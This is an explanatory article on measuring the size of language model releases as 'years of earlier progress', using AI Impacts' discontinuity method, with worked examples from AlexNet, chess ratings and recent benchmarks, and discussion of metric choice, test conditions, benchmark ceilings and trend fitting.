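# Measuring Language Model Releases in Years of Earlier Progress

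## What counting years of progress means and where the method came from

Counting years of progress measures the size of a technological advance by comparing it with the trend that came before it. The research group AI Impacts developed the method for a study of sudden jumps in technologies such as ships, bridges and explosives. It applies just as well to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A new model usually scores higher than the one before it, so a higher score is unsurprising by itself. It is more useful to know how far the score is above what the trend would have given by that date, and how many years of earlier progress that difference equals.

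AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same progress. Suppose the best score on a reading test has risen by 4 points a year and is now 60. A year later, a new model scores 84, when the trend predicted 64. The 24-point gain would have taken six years at the old rate but took only one, so the model came about five years early. If scores had been rising by 12 points a year, the same gain would have put the model only one year ahead.

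### Why AI Impacts counted jumps

The magazine Discover reported that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also in Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, and that the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt technological change. The group was interested in history because people disagree about how AI will reach human-level ability. Some expect a sudden leap, and others expect current trends to continue. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for evidence on this question in other technologies. If sudden leaps are common in general, one should be readier to expect them in AI, and if they are rare, anyone who predicts one needs a special reason.

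AI Impacts argued that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power sharply and to be dangerous. Another of the group's pages, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, lists scenarios that arguably depend on a large jump. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) These include a single party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and one deployment mattering more than all the others. How much effort to spend preparing for these scenarios therefore depends partly on how likely large jumps are.

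### What the count found

By April 2020, when AI Impacts last made large changes to its main page, the group had examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, which it calls discontinuities. Thirty-nine of them were worth a century or more. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, since one event can move several trends at once. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, produced a jump in the speed of both passenger travel and military payload delivery across the ocean.

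Many of those jumps occurred in data too sparse or erratic for anyone to predict the next point with confidence. For each jump, a researcher at AI Impacts therefore judged whether it departed clearly from a well-established trend, and the group called it robust if it did. Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. Ten events produced a robust jump worth at least a century of earlier progress.

Nuclear weapons were worth about seven thousand years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. These results depend on the metric, the quantity tracked over time, and the same invention can give a different result on another metric. AI Impacts could not clearly show that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, though it thought the evidence was weak. Penicillin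 caused no ten-year jump in progress on reducing American deaths from syphilis.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump equal to a century of earlier progress. Within a trend, about one new data point in seventy was such a jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of the trend's total progress. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures don't estimate how common jumps are in technology generally. It gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, and the bounty, and it searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. It left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts warns that its cases probably lean heavily towards large jumps, and it offers the totals as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

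The jumps also cluster by type of metric. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance that are close to the purpose of the whole activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Sixteen trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends in performance contained two, neither as large as a century of earlier progress. A language model's score on a broad test is probably more like a measure of performance, which would suggest that jumps should be rare. Six trends are weak evidence for that, though, and a score on one narrow test may be more like a product feature.

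Several jumps came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Until 1956, the flight airspeed record grew by an average of 16 miles per hour a year. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, then beat the record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record grew by an average of 129 miles per hour a year from then on. A figure in years describes only the jump, not the faster trend that followed.

### The two AI cases, and the missing one

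Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. Neither contained a jump of ten years.

One was image recognition, the subject of ImageNet, an annual competition first held in 2010 in which research teams built programs to label photographs. In its first two years, every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts that result three years ahead of the trend when measured by the raw error rate, four years by its logarithm, and six years by its reciprocal. All three estimates are well short of ten years. They are also unreliable, because the competition had run only twice before, so the earlier pace rests on a single year's change. AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. The estimates are therefore only weak evidence that AlexNet was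 no great leap.

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and calculates an Elo rating for each from its wins and losses. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, reports steady progress in the best program's rating each year from 1984 to 2018, with one visible jump of four years in 2008. Part of that jump probably came from faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a strong new program. Using an earlier graph of the same ratings, AI Impacts described the jump as a bit over five years and dated it to 2007, so two careful readings of one trend can differ by more than a year. The ratings show no ten-year jump when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they cover ordinary chess software and so are poor evidence about the effect of a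 special machine.

AI Impacts never published a case study of a language model. AlexNet and chess are the only AI entries in its wiki's list of cases. The main page there dates from March 2021, ten months after GPT-3 appeared, and by then AI Impacts had not changed the totals or added a language model. A separate page, AI Impacts' *AI performance trends*, last edited in February 2023, only links to two outside collections of benchmark results. Any figure in years for a language model therefore comes from someone else's use of the method or from new calculations on published scores.

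The gap matters because language models are the natural place to look for the kind of evidence that AI Impacts said would change its view. In its page on AGI, published in 2018 and updated in May 2020, the group wrote that it was unpersuaded by the arguments for a large jump but considered the question open. It also admitted that it had not looked especially closely at AI progress beyond its own cases. It said its view would shift if it found at least one substantial jump in recent AI, on a metric that people had already been working to improve.

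### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI trained GPT-2, for instance, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). To predict such varied text well, a model has to learn much more than grammar. The text includes questions with answers and passages with translations, so a model that can plausibly continue it can also answer questions and translate to some degree.

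The most direct test of such a model is how well it predicts text that it has not seen. The usual measure is perplexity, for which lower is better. At each word the model assigns a probability to the word that really comes next. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities for a text of N words, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. Its loss is the natural log of its perplexity, ln 8, or about 2.08. Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by about 0.69, so a fall from 80 to 40 lowers the loss as much as a fall from 8 to 4, even though the first is ten times as large in perplexity. Anyone who measures progress in years therefore has to choose between loss and perplexity as the scale.

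Most other tests are benchmarks, which Wikipedia's *Language model benchmark* defines as standardised tests of performance on language tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers, often by the percentage correct. Because the questions are fixed, scores from different years are comparable, at least if the test conditions stay the same too.

Scores on the same benchmark often come from different test conditions. For years the usual way to do well on a benchmark was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI tested GPT-2 zero-shot, using the task's data only for the final test and not for training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguished tests by the number of worked examples in the prompt.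 Zero-shot tests give the model an instruction and no examples, one-shot tests give it one example, and few-shot tests typically give it between 10 and 100. The model itself does not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Changing only the prompt therefore raised the score by nearly seven points, which could equal several years of progress on a benchmark where scores rise slowly.

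Reasoning models are a newer development. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the first, o1, which the company trained with reinforcement learning, a process that rewards a model for good results. The model learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, correcting mistakes and dropping approaches that are failing. OpenAI found that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think when answering. One reasoning model can therefore have several scores on the same benchmark, depending on how much computing the tester lets it use.

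### The releases in question

GPT-2 dates from 14 February 2019, when OpenAI published the full model's scores. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse, but a series of records uses the date of the score. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. GPT-4 came nearly three years later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Fortune).

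OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Users got an early version, o1-preview, that day, but the announcement also gave scores for o1 itself. OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, on 16 April 2025 and described the release as "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities" (OpenAI, 2025).

Around the start of 2026, more people began to describe AI progress as sudden. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in early January that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt like "an inflection point" at which many harder coding problems suddenly came within reach. A later review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, has a section headed "AI capabilities jump, then flatten out". Counting progress in years is a way to check such impressions, and for the models of 2026 the count can use broader metrics than a single test.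 The research organisation Epoch AI has used several to examine whether progress has sped up, including its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of task a model can handle.

GPT-2 came out a little under eight years before December 2026. To count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, a single release would have to make more progress than would have been made in that whole time at the earlier pace.

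## Calculating the size of a jump

Calculating the size of a jump takes three scores and their dates: the new release's score, the best score before it, and a still earlier score to measure how fast progress had been. The result depends heavily on which earlier scores are used.

### The procedure

AI Impacts applies the calculation to each new point in a trend. It has five steps:

1. List the record series, meaning the best known score at each date, whoever achieved it.
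2. Take the last record before the release. The gain is the difference between that record and the new score.
3. Set the earlier rate, which is the average yearly progress over a chosen period ending with the last record.
4. Divide the gain by the earlier rate. This gives the gross years: how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain.
5. Subtract the time that has passed since the last record. This gives the net years: how early the release came. AI Impacts uses net years as the size of a jump.

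Let s₀ be the score at the start of the chosen period, s₁ the last record and s₂ the new score, with t₀, t₁ and t₂ as their dates in years. If the trend is linear, so that scores change by the same amount each year, then

earlier rate = (s₁ − s₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

gross years = (s₂ − s₁) / earlier rate

net years = gross years − (t₂ − t₁)

If the trend is exponential, scores change by the same percentage each year, and the logarithm of each score replaces the score itself:

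earlier rate = (ln s₁ − ln s₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

gross years = (ln s₂ − ln s₁) / earlier rate

The last step stays the same. Logarithms to any base give the same answer, because the base cancels in the division. The formulas also work for metrics where lower is better, such as perplexity, since the gain and the rate are then both negative.

In AI Impacts' example, the last record is 600 units and progress has been two units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a net jump of 95 years. The earlier trend would have reached 610 units by then, so the new record is 190 units above it, which is also 95 years of progress.

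That example assumes a linear trend. Suppose the record had been 500 units fifty years before it reached 600, which fits a rate of two units a year. On an exponential trend through the same two points, the step from 600 to 800 is worth about 79 gross years and 74 net years, 21 fewer in each case than on the linear trend.

### AlexNet, with the shortest possible trend

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports the ImageNet results. Each program could offer five labels for an image, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The winning error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. The earlier rate of progress was 2.4 percentage points a year, so AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points equals 3.9 gross years, or 2.9 net years, which AI Impacts rounds to three.

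AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. It therefore also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. The table shows all three versions, calculated here from the published error rates, and the error rate AlexNet would have needed for a jump of ten net years.

| Scale | Gross years | Net years | Error rate needed for ten net years |
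|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3.9 | 2.9 | Impossible |
| Logarithm of error rate | 5.1 | 4.1 | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 6.7 | 5.7 | 13.3% |

On the raw error rate, no program could have made a ten-year jump in 2012. At 2.4 points a year, going from 25.8% to zero is worth 10.75 gross years, so even a perfect program would have been only 9.75 net years early. AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet made no ten-year jump on this scale would therefore have been the same for any program. The other two scales do allow such a jump, and AlexNet did not make one on either.

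Sampling error alone makes the earlier rate very uncertain. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that a 2012 entry with an error rate of 26.2% had a 99.9% confidence interval of about half a point either way. If the 2010 and 2011 scores were each off by half a point in opposite directions, the earlier rate could be as low as 1.4 or as high as 3.4 points a year. AlexNet would then be between 1.6 and 6.1 net years early on the raw error rate. The organisers also changed the object categories between the competitions. Russakovsky and colleagues still considered the results comparable, because the competition kept the same number of categories and about as many training images.

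AlexNet's team also submitted entries trained on extra images, which lowered the error rate to 15.3%. That score would give 3.4 net years, but it does not belong in the same series as scores from programs that used only the images provided. The writer Gwern Branwen disputes AI Impacts' verdict on ImageNet.

### Chess, with a long and regular trend

The chess ratings give a much steadier earlier rate. In the year-end list that AI Impacts used, the best program had an Elo rating of 1631 in 1984, 2935 in 2007 and 3238 in 2008. The rating rose by an average of 56.7 points a year from 1984 to 2007, then by 303 points in the following year. That jump is 5.3 gross years, or 4.3 net years.

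A four-year jump is far below AI Impacts' threshold, but it stood out more than any other point in the series because the rest was so smooth. The same calculation for every other year from 1986 to 2018 gives a next-largest jump of only 1.3 net years, in 1999.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the computers introduced in 2008 had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and raised ratings by an average of 120 points. Without those 120 points, the jump shrinks from 4.3 net years to 2.2. Grace also found large jumps at about the same time in two other rating lists, whose testers had not changed their hardware, so the new program was also a real advance.

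The 2008 record came five years early, because the earlier trend would have reached that rating in 2013. The best rating also stayed at or below its 2008 level until that year.

### Why the rules are as they are

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, because one point gives no rate. Two points are enough to calculate a rate but cannot show whether the trend is a line or a curve, as with AlexNet. It also does not count a jump if it suspects earlier records are missing, since an unknown record could account for most of the gain.

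Without a full series, a related one can sometimes set a limit on the earlier rate. When AI Impacts studied the Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of 1858, it had no long data series for the world's largest ships, but it had one for the Royal Navy's largest ships. The world record is always at least as large as the navy's record, and three years before the Great Eastern it was only about 4% larger. The world record therefore could not have been rising much faster than the navy's. AI Impacts estimated that, at the navy's rate, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early.

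AI Impacts calculates the earlier rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, not from a line of best fit. It considers this a reasonable estimate of yearly progress because a researcher has already picked a period in which the trend looks consistent. The average is easy to check, and it starts the calculation from a level that someone had reached. The two methods give similar results on a regular trend. For example, a line of best fit through the chess ratings from 1984 to 2007 rises by about 53 points a year, which would make the 2008 jump 4.7 net years instead of 4.3.

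The average's weakness is that it depends entirely on its two endpoints. For example, the best chess rating rose by 196 points in 1985 alone, so starting the trend at the end of 1985 instead of 1984 lowers the earlier rate to about 50 points a year and raises the 2008 jump to 5.0 net years. An unusually high last record makes the next release's jump smaller, because it raises the earlier rate and reduces the gain over that record.

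The subtraction in the last step keeps a late catch-up from counting as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, it has only returned to its trend, and the result is zero net years. In 1884, the Washington Monument became the tallest structure ever built, beating a record of 160 metres that had stood since 1311. It added about nine metres, or 679 gross years of progress at the very slow earlier rate. Subtracting the 573 years without a new record leaves 106 net years, in line with the jump of over a hundred years in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*.

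AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth between ten and a hundred net years, and large if it is worth a hundred or more. These thresholds are arbitrary round numbers, but they limit the study to jumps well beyond ordinary variation. Because they are the same for every technology, they are much harder to reach on a metric with a short history. Chess had a 23-year trend, so a program released a year after the last record could have reached ten net years by gaining about half as many points as the best rating had gained over those 23 years. AlexNet had a one-year trend, so it would have needed eleven times all the progress measured since the competition began. Many language model benchmarks are only a few years old, so the absence of a ten-year jump on one of them is weaker evidence of smooth progress than the same result in chess.

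AI Impacts judged robustness separately from size. The formula gives an exact number even when the earlier points are so few or scattered that many different trends would fit them. AI Impacts judged 14 of the 39 large jumps to be robust, compared with 6 of the 49 moderate ones.

A large jump can fail this test while a much smaller one passes. The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was nearly 10,000 years early on the trend for the tallest structure ever built. AI Impacts did not count that jump as robust, because there had been so little earlier progress to compare it with. The tower was only 54 years early on the trend for the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time, which had been rising by about two metres a year since 1874. AI Impacts counted this jump as robust, although it had doubts about the recent trend because it had only four data points.

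### Gross years reported as net years

The most common mistake in reporting these figures is to give gross years as if they were net. Suppose scores on a benchmark have been rising by 5 points a year, and a new model beats a three-year-old record by 55 points. The gain equals 11 gross years of progress, but 3 years have passed since the record was set, so the model is only 8 net years early. It therefore falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, though the gross figure would exceed it.

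The gross and net figures always differ by the time since the last record. Mistaking the gross figure for the net one hardly matters if that record is two months old. It matters most after a long gap, and when the figure is close to ten. It also makes ordinary progress look impressive. For example, a model that arrives exactly on trend three years after the last record represents three gross years of progress but is zero net years early.

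The wording of a claim often does not make clear whether it refers to gross or net years. AI Impacts describes its AlexNet figures as "years of progress at previous rates", which sounds like gross years, but its figures of 3, 4 and 6 match the net years in the table above. The gross years would round to 4, 5 and 7.

AI Impacts may have given two sizes for the chess jump because it made the subtraction for only one of them. Its page on AGI defines the size of a jump without mentioning the subtraction, and the page's figure of a bit over five years fits the 5.3 gross years calculated above. The four years in the case study fit the 4.3 net years. This match is not proof, because a trend that starts in 1985 gives 5.0 net years, which is also close to the figure on the AGI page.

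The surest way to check a claim is to redo the calculation from the scores and dates. If the claim gives only a number of years, the reader first needs the date of the previous record to calculate net years. A phrase such as "five years of progress in one year" gives both the gross years (five) and the elapsed time (one year), so the jump is four net years.

Another mistake is to subtract the elapsed time twice. Someone who measures how far a new score is above the trend line on its release date and divides that distance by the earlier rate already has the net years. In the example with 600 and 800 units, this method gives 95 years, and subtracting another five would wrongly give 90.

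## Choosing a metric and collecting the earlier records

The choice of metric can determine the result. For cotton gins alone, AI Impacts listed eight ways to measure progress, from the cotton a machine cleans per minute in a laboratory to the number of injured workers. Language models have even more metrics to choose from, because a new model often comes with a long table of scores.

A metric is usable if people were already trying to improve it, if it has several dated records from before the release, and if the new model took the same test under the same conditions as the earlier record holders.

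### Metrics that people were trying to improve

AI Impacts left out metrics that would contain jumps for uninteresting reasons. Some are so obscure that someone must have built them to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to a researcher's street over the period when her household discovered that the store was the cheapest. Others matter to nobody, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. AI Impacts also left out close copies of metrics it already knew had jumped. For example, after finding a jump in explosive power per gram, it would have learned little from dividing that figure by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb.

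All these mistakes are easy to make with language models. Anyone can collect fifty questions that the old model fails and the new one passes, and the result will look like an enormous jump. Developers can get a similar effect by choosing which scores to announce after seeing them.

One safeguard is to use only benchmarks that several developers had reported before the release. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 benchmarks in 61 developers' reports from January 2022 to November 2025. To pick out those in lasting use, they selected only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the reports. It also helps to check whether the new announcement omits any benchmarks the company reported for its previous model.

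The type of metric matters too. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in product features. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for all other metrics. For jumps of a century or more, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Part of the difference may be that product features are easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find. Grace also left open whether trends jump less when people work harder and more directly on them. Requiring that people were trying to improve a metric is still sensible, because a jump on a neglected one may only mean that someone finally tried.

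Some metrics jump because they don't count progress until it passes a threshold. AI Impacts found ten events with a robust jump of a century or more, and four of them were in its three trends for speed across the Atlantic. Planes became faster every year after 1903, but none of that progress affected the record until a plane could fly the whole way without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record ocean liner. Grace estimated that if the Wright brothers' plane could have crossed at its top speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. A coding benchmark that gives credit only for a fully working program has a similar threshold, so it can leave out years of steady improvement in programs that almost work.

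### Finding the earlier records

For years the obvious place to find earlier records was Papers with Code, a website that listed the best score on each benchmark and the paper it came from. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025 (Codesota, 2026, *Papers with Code, retired*). The last public copy of its data is still on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody updates it. An engineer at the AI company Hugging Face relaunched the site in May 2026 and had added about 3,000 results a week later (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). The research institute Ai2 stopped accepting entries to its own leaderboards in 2025 but planned to keep past results visible.

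For recent models, the best source is Epoch AI's benchmarking database, which anyone can download. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and documents its settings. However, it can't test models that their developers kept to themselves, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, so a series built only from its own tests could miss a record. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the earlier records must come mainly from research papers, which usually list the best previous result beside their own.

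AI Impacts searched most carefully just before an apparent jump, because a missing record matters most there. When it knew only that a record was between, for example, 10 and 12 units, it used 10. It noted the alternative if 12 was likely and would change the size of the next jump. The lower figure makes the next jump larger, so the jump is worth calculating with both figures.

Scores from different sources do not always agree. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes such gaps to differences in test settings. But most developers' own GPQA scores are close to Epoch AI's, so a series that mixes the two is often acceptable on that benchmark.

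### Matching the test conditions

A change in test conditions can look like progress. The table shows how much conditions alone have changed scores, and how many months of progress each difference would equal on a benchmark where the record rises by 13 points a year. The scores come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, and the conversions into months are our own.

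| What changed | Model and benchmark | Largest difference | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that gives the model its tools and instructions | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | 11 points | 10 months |
| The same | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | 15 points | 14 months |
| Programming interface used to reach the model | A MiniMax model on tau-bench | 23 points | 21 months |
| Memory and processing power available to the model's programs | A Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | 6 months |

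Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than three points on tests of this kind unless the conditions are known to match.

Prompts matter less than they did for GPT-3, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that range.

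The best solution is to give the old and new models the same test under the same conditions. If that is impossible, a model that has taken both versions of a test can link the two series. The difference between its two scores estimates how much of a later gain comes from the new conditions, as the 120-point effect of faster computers did for the chess ratings. Test sets also change when their makers correct mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the corrected version as a separate benchmark and uses the new score when a model has scores on both.

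Some differences in test conditions amount to a choice between metrics. The best score by any system and the best zero-shot score are both reasonable to track, but they have different record holders and different earlier rates of progress. Whether to limit spending is also a choice of metric. Epoch AI's index uses each model's highest score across its thinking settings, which fits defining a record as the best known result. But if running a new model costs a hundred times as much per question as running the last record holder, part of the gain comes from the extra spending. A second series with a fixed budget per question can show how much of the gain remains without it.

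Perplexity needs its own check. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers divide text into them in different ways. Older results often give the loss per word and newer ones the loss per token. If both cover the whole text, the conversion is

loss per word = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of words)

Suppose a model divides a text of 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 2.5 per token. Its loss per word is 3.25, so its perplexity is about 12 per token but 26 per word. If an older model also had a perplexity of 26 per word, comparing that figure with the new model's 12 per token would make perplexity appear to have halved, even though the two models perform equally well.

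### Dating a release

The end of a model's training, the announcement of its scores and its release to users can be far apart. DeepMind (2021) announced Gopher on 8 December 2021 but had trained it in December 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and had trained it sometime in the previous seven months or so. The gap between the two models is about 18 months by announcement date, but only 7 to 14 months by training date.

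Suppose Gopher's gain over GPT-3 on some test was worth two gross years. Gopher would be half a year early if both models were dated by announcement, and between 0.8 and 1.4 years early if they were dated by training, with the same earlier rate of progress. The choice of date can also change the order of the records. The large models that several companies published during 2021 come before Gopher when dated by announcement but could come after it when dated by training.

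A year's difference in dating matters a great deal for language models, whose records often last only months, though it hardly matters for a jump of a century. The most practical choice is the date a score became public, because AI Impacts tracks the best known result and companies often keep their training dates private. When AI Impacts knew only that progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, it likewise used the later year. Training dates are better for studying what a laboratory could do at a given time, if they are available for every model in the series. Using a training date for the new model and an announcement date for the old one makes the gap too short and the jump too large.

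Epoch AI's database dates each score by the model's release, even if the test took place much later. For example, its GPQA Diamond results include a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, although the benchmark came out that November. Such scores fill gaps in the record series and help to set the earlier rate of progress. But the developers of those models could not have been trying to improve a metric that did not yet exist, so progress may have sped up afterwards simply because developers began to work on it.

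### How the ceiling limits a jump

Every benchmark limits the size of a jump, as ImageNet's raw error rate did in 2012. With s₁ as the last record and a linear trend,

largest possible gross years = (ceiling − s₁) / earlier rate

If the record is 75% and has been rising by 13 points a year, a perfect score would add 25 points, worth 25 / 13, or 1.9 gross years. If the record is six months old, the limit is 1.4 net years, so no model could reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on this benchmark. A ten-year jump from the same record would be possible only if the record had been rising by less than 2.4 points a year.

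If a record would climb steadily from zero to the ceiling in two years, no jump on that benchmark can exceed two gross years. Most recent benchmarks therefore can't measure larger jumps. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimated that most benchmarks now last only months before models approach the top, and that very good ones may last a year or two. Anyone using such a benchmark should report the largest possible jump next to the measured one.

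Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning roughly that the test could no longer reliably separate the five best models. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks had private questions.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' formula. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the scores look much less certain. On a 198-question test with scores near 90%, the best five models could be almost 7 points apart and still count as highly saturated. With the usual formula for sampling error, the limit would be about 2 points. The classification also includes benchmarks on which the top models do equally badly, which still have plenty of room for a jump. Calculating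 the room left on each benchmark is therefore safer than relying on a label.

The effective ceiling can also be well below 100%, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI therefore adjusts scores on the first version of FrontierMath for its error rate. With errors in 43% of the problems, the ceiling is about 57%, so a record of 40% would leave room for a gain of 17 points instead of 60. At 13 points a year, this lowers the largest possible jump from 4.6 gross years to 1.3.

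High scores are also harder to interpret. The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model to estimate a system's Epoch Capabilities Index from its score on FrontierMath's hardest problems. A score of 50% gives the index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% gives it only to within 4. These figures depend on the essay's simplified assumptions, but any benchmark poorly distinguishes strong models once they all answer nearly every question correctly.

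### The argument that capability has no natural scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that scores can usually rank models, but that no existing measure of AI shows how far apart they are in capability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but ten points on a benchmark may represent different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

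METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lewis gives it as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Treating minutes as a direct measure of capability would give the strange result that this one update added more capability than the entire earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only 1.3 doublings.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, makes a similar point about FrontierMath, which it describes as a set of 300 problems. A 20-point rise could mean that a model has become better at mathematics in general, or that it has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.

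Counting in years avoids part of this difficulty because the gain and the earlier rate both use points, which cancel when the gain is divided by the rate. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result. On a linear trend, rescaling a test so that random guessing scores zero doesn't change it either. The same essay accepts that ratios can cancel arbitrary units this way but warns that they still mislead near a ceiling.

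Stretching the scale unevenly changes the result. Suppose the record rises from 20 to 40 in two years, and a new model scores 70 a year later. At the earlier rate of 10 points a year, the new model's 30-point gain is worth three gross years, or two net years after subtracting the year that passed. Squaring every score keeps the models in the same order, but the record now rises from 400 to 1,600, or 600 points a year, and the new model scores 4,900. Its gain is then worth 5.5 gross years, or 4.5 net years. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, neither answer is more correct than the other.

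The scale matters because a new record is above every earlier score, so converting it to years requires estimating when the old trend would have reached it. Other measures of time need no such estimate. If a second company matches a rival's score eight months later, the lag is eight months on any scale that keeps the scores in order. The length of time a record stands doesn't depend on the choice among such scales either. But neither measure can replace net years, because both depend on what happens after the release rather than on the trend before it.

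Lewis's argument therefore limits what a figure in years can mean, but the figure still has meaning. Anyone can check from the scores whether a model is two years early on a benchmark, assuming a linear trend. The much stronger claim that it is two years early in capability requires evidence that equal gains in score are equal gains in capability. Practical effects can also differ from the measured jump. Lewis thinks that AI agents have transformed programming, although the time horizon stayed on trend while this happened.

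AI Impacts' historical cases have the same limitation. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early in size, but not necessarily in usefulness. Grace notes that its owners apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it.

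## Choosing the curve and the period that set the earlier rate

Measuring a release's jump in years requires an estimate of how fast progress was before it. That estimate depends on the curve fitted to earlier scores and the date the fit starts. A curve that is steeper at its end generally gives a smaller jump, because it would have reached the new score sooner.

### AI Impacts' default choices

AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and doesn't usually search for a curve that fits better. It tends to treat a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upwards, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. This restriction is useful because a flexible enough curve can pass through any set of points, so anyone free to pick one can make most jumps disappear.

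The group reconsiders the starting date at each new record. For example, if a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep, the group might judge a 1992 record against a straight line starting in 1967 rather than an exponential curve starting in 1900.

AI Impacts accepts a faster rate as normal only after two big gains in a row, so the third fast record is the first that it judges against the faster rate. Suppose a record rises from 0 to 20 points over four years, then rises by 15 points in each of the next three. The first 15-point gain counts as two net years at the old rate of 5 points a year. By the second, the average since the start has risen to 7 points a year, so the gain counts as 1.1 net years. The third counts as zero net years because it is measured against the new trend of 15 points a year.

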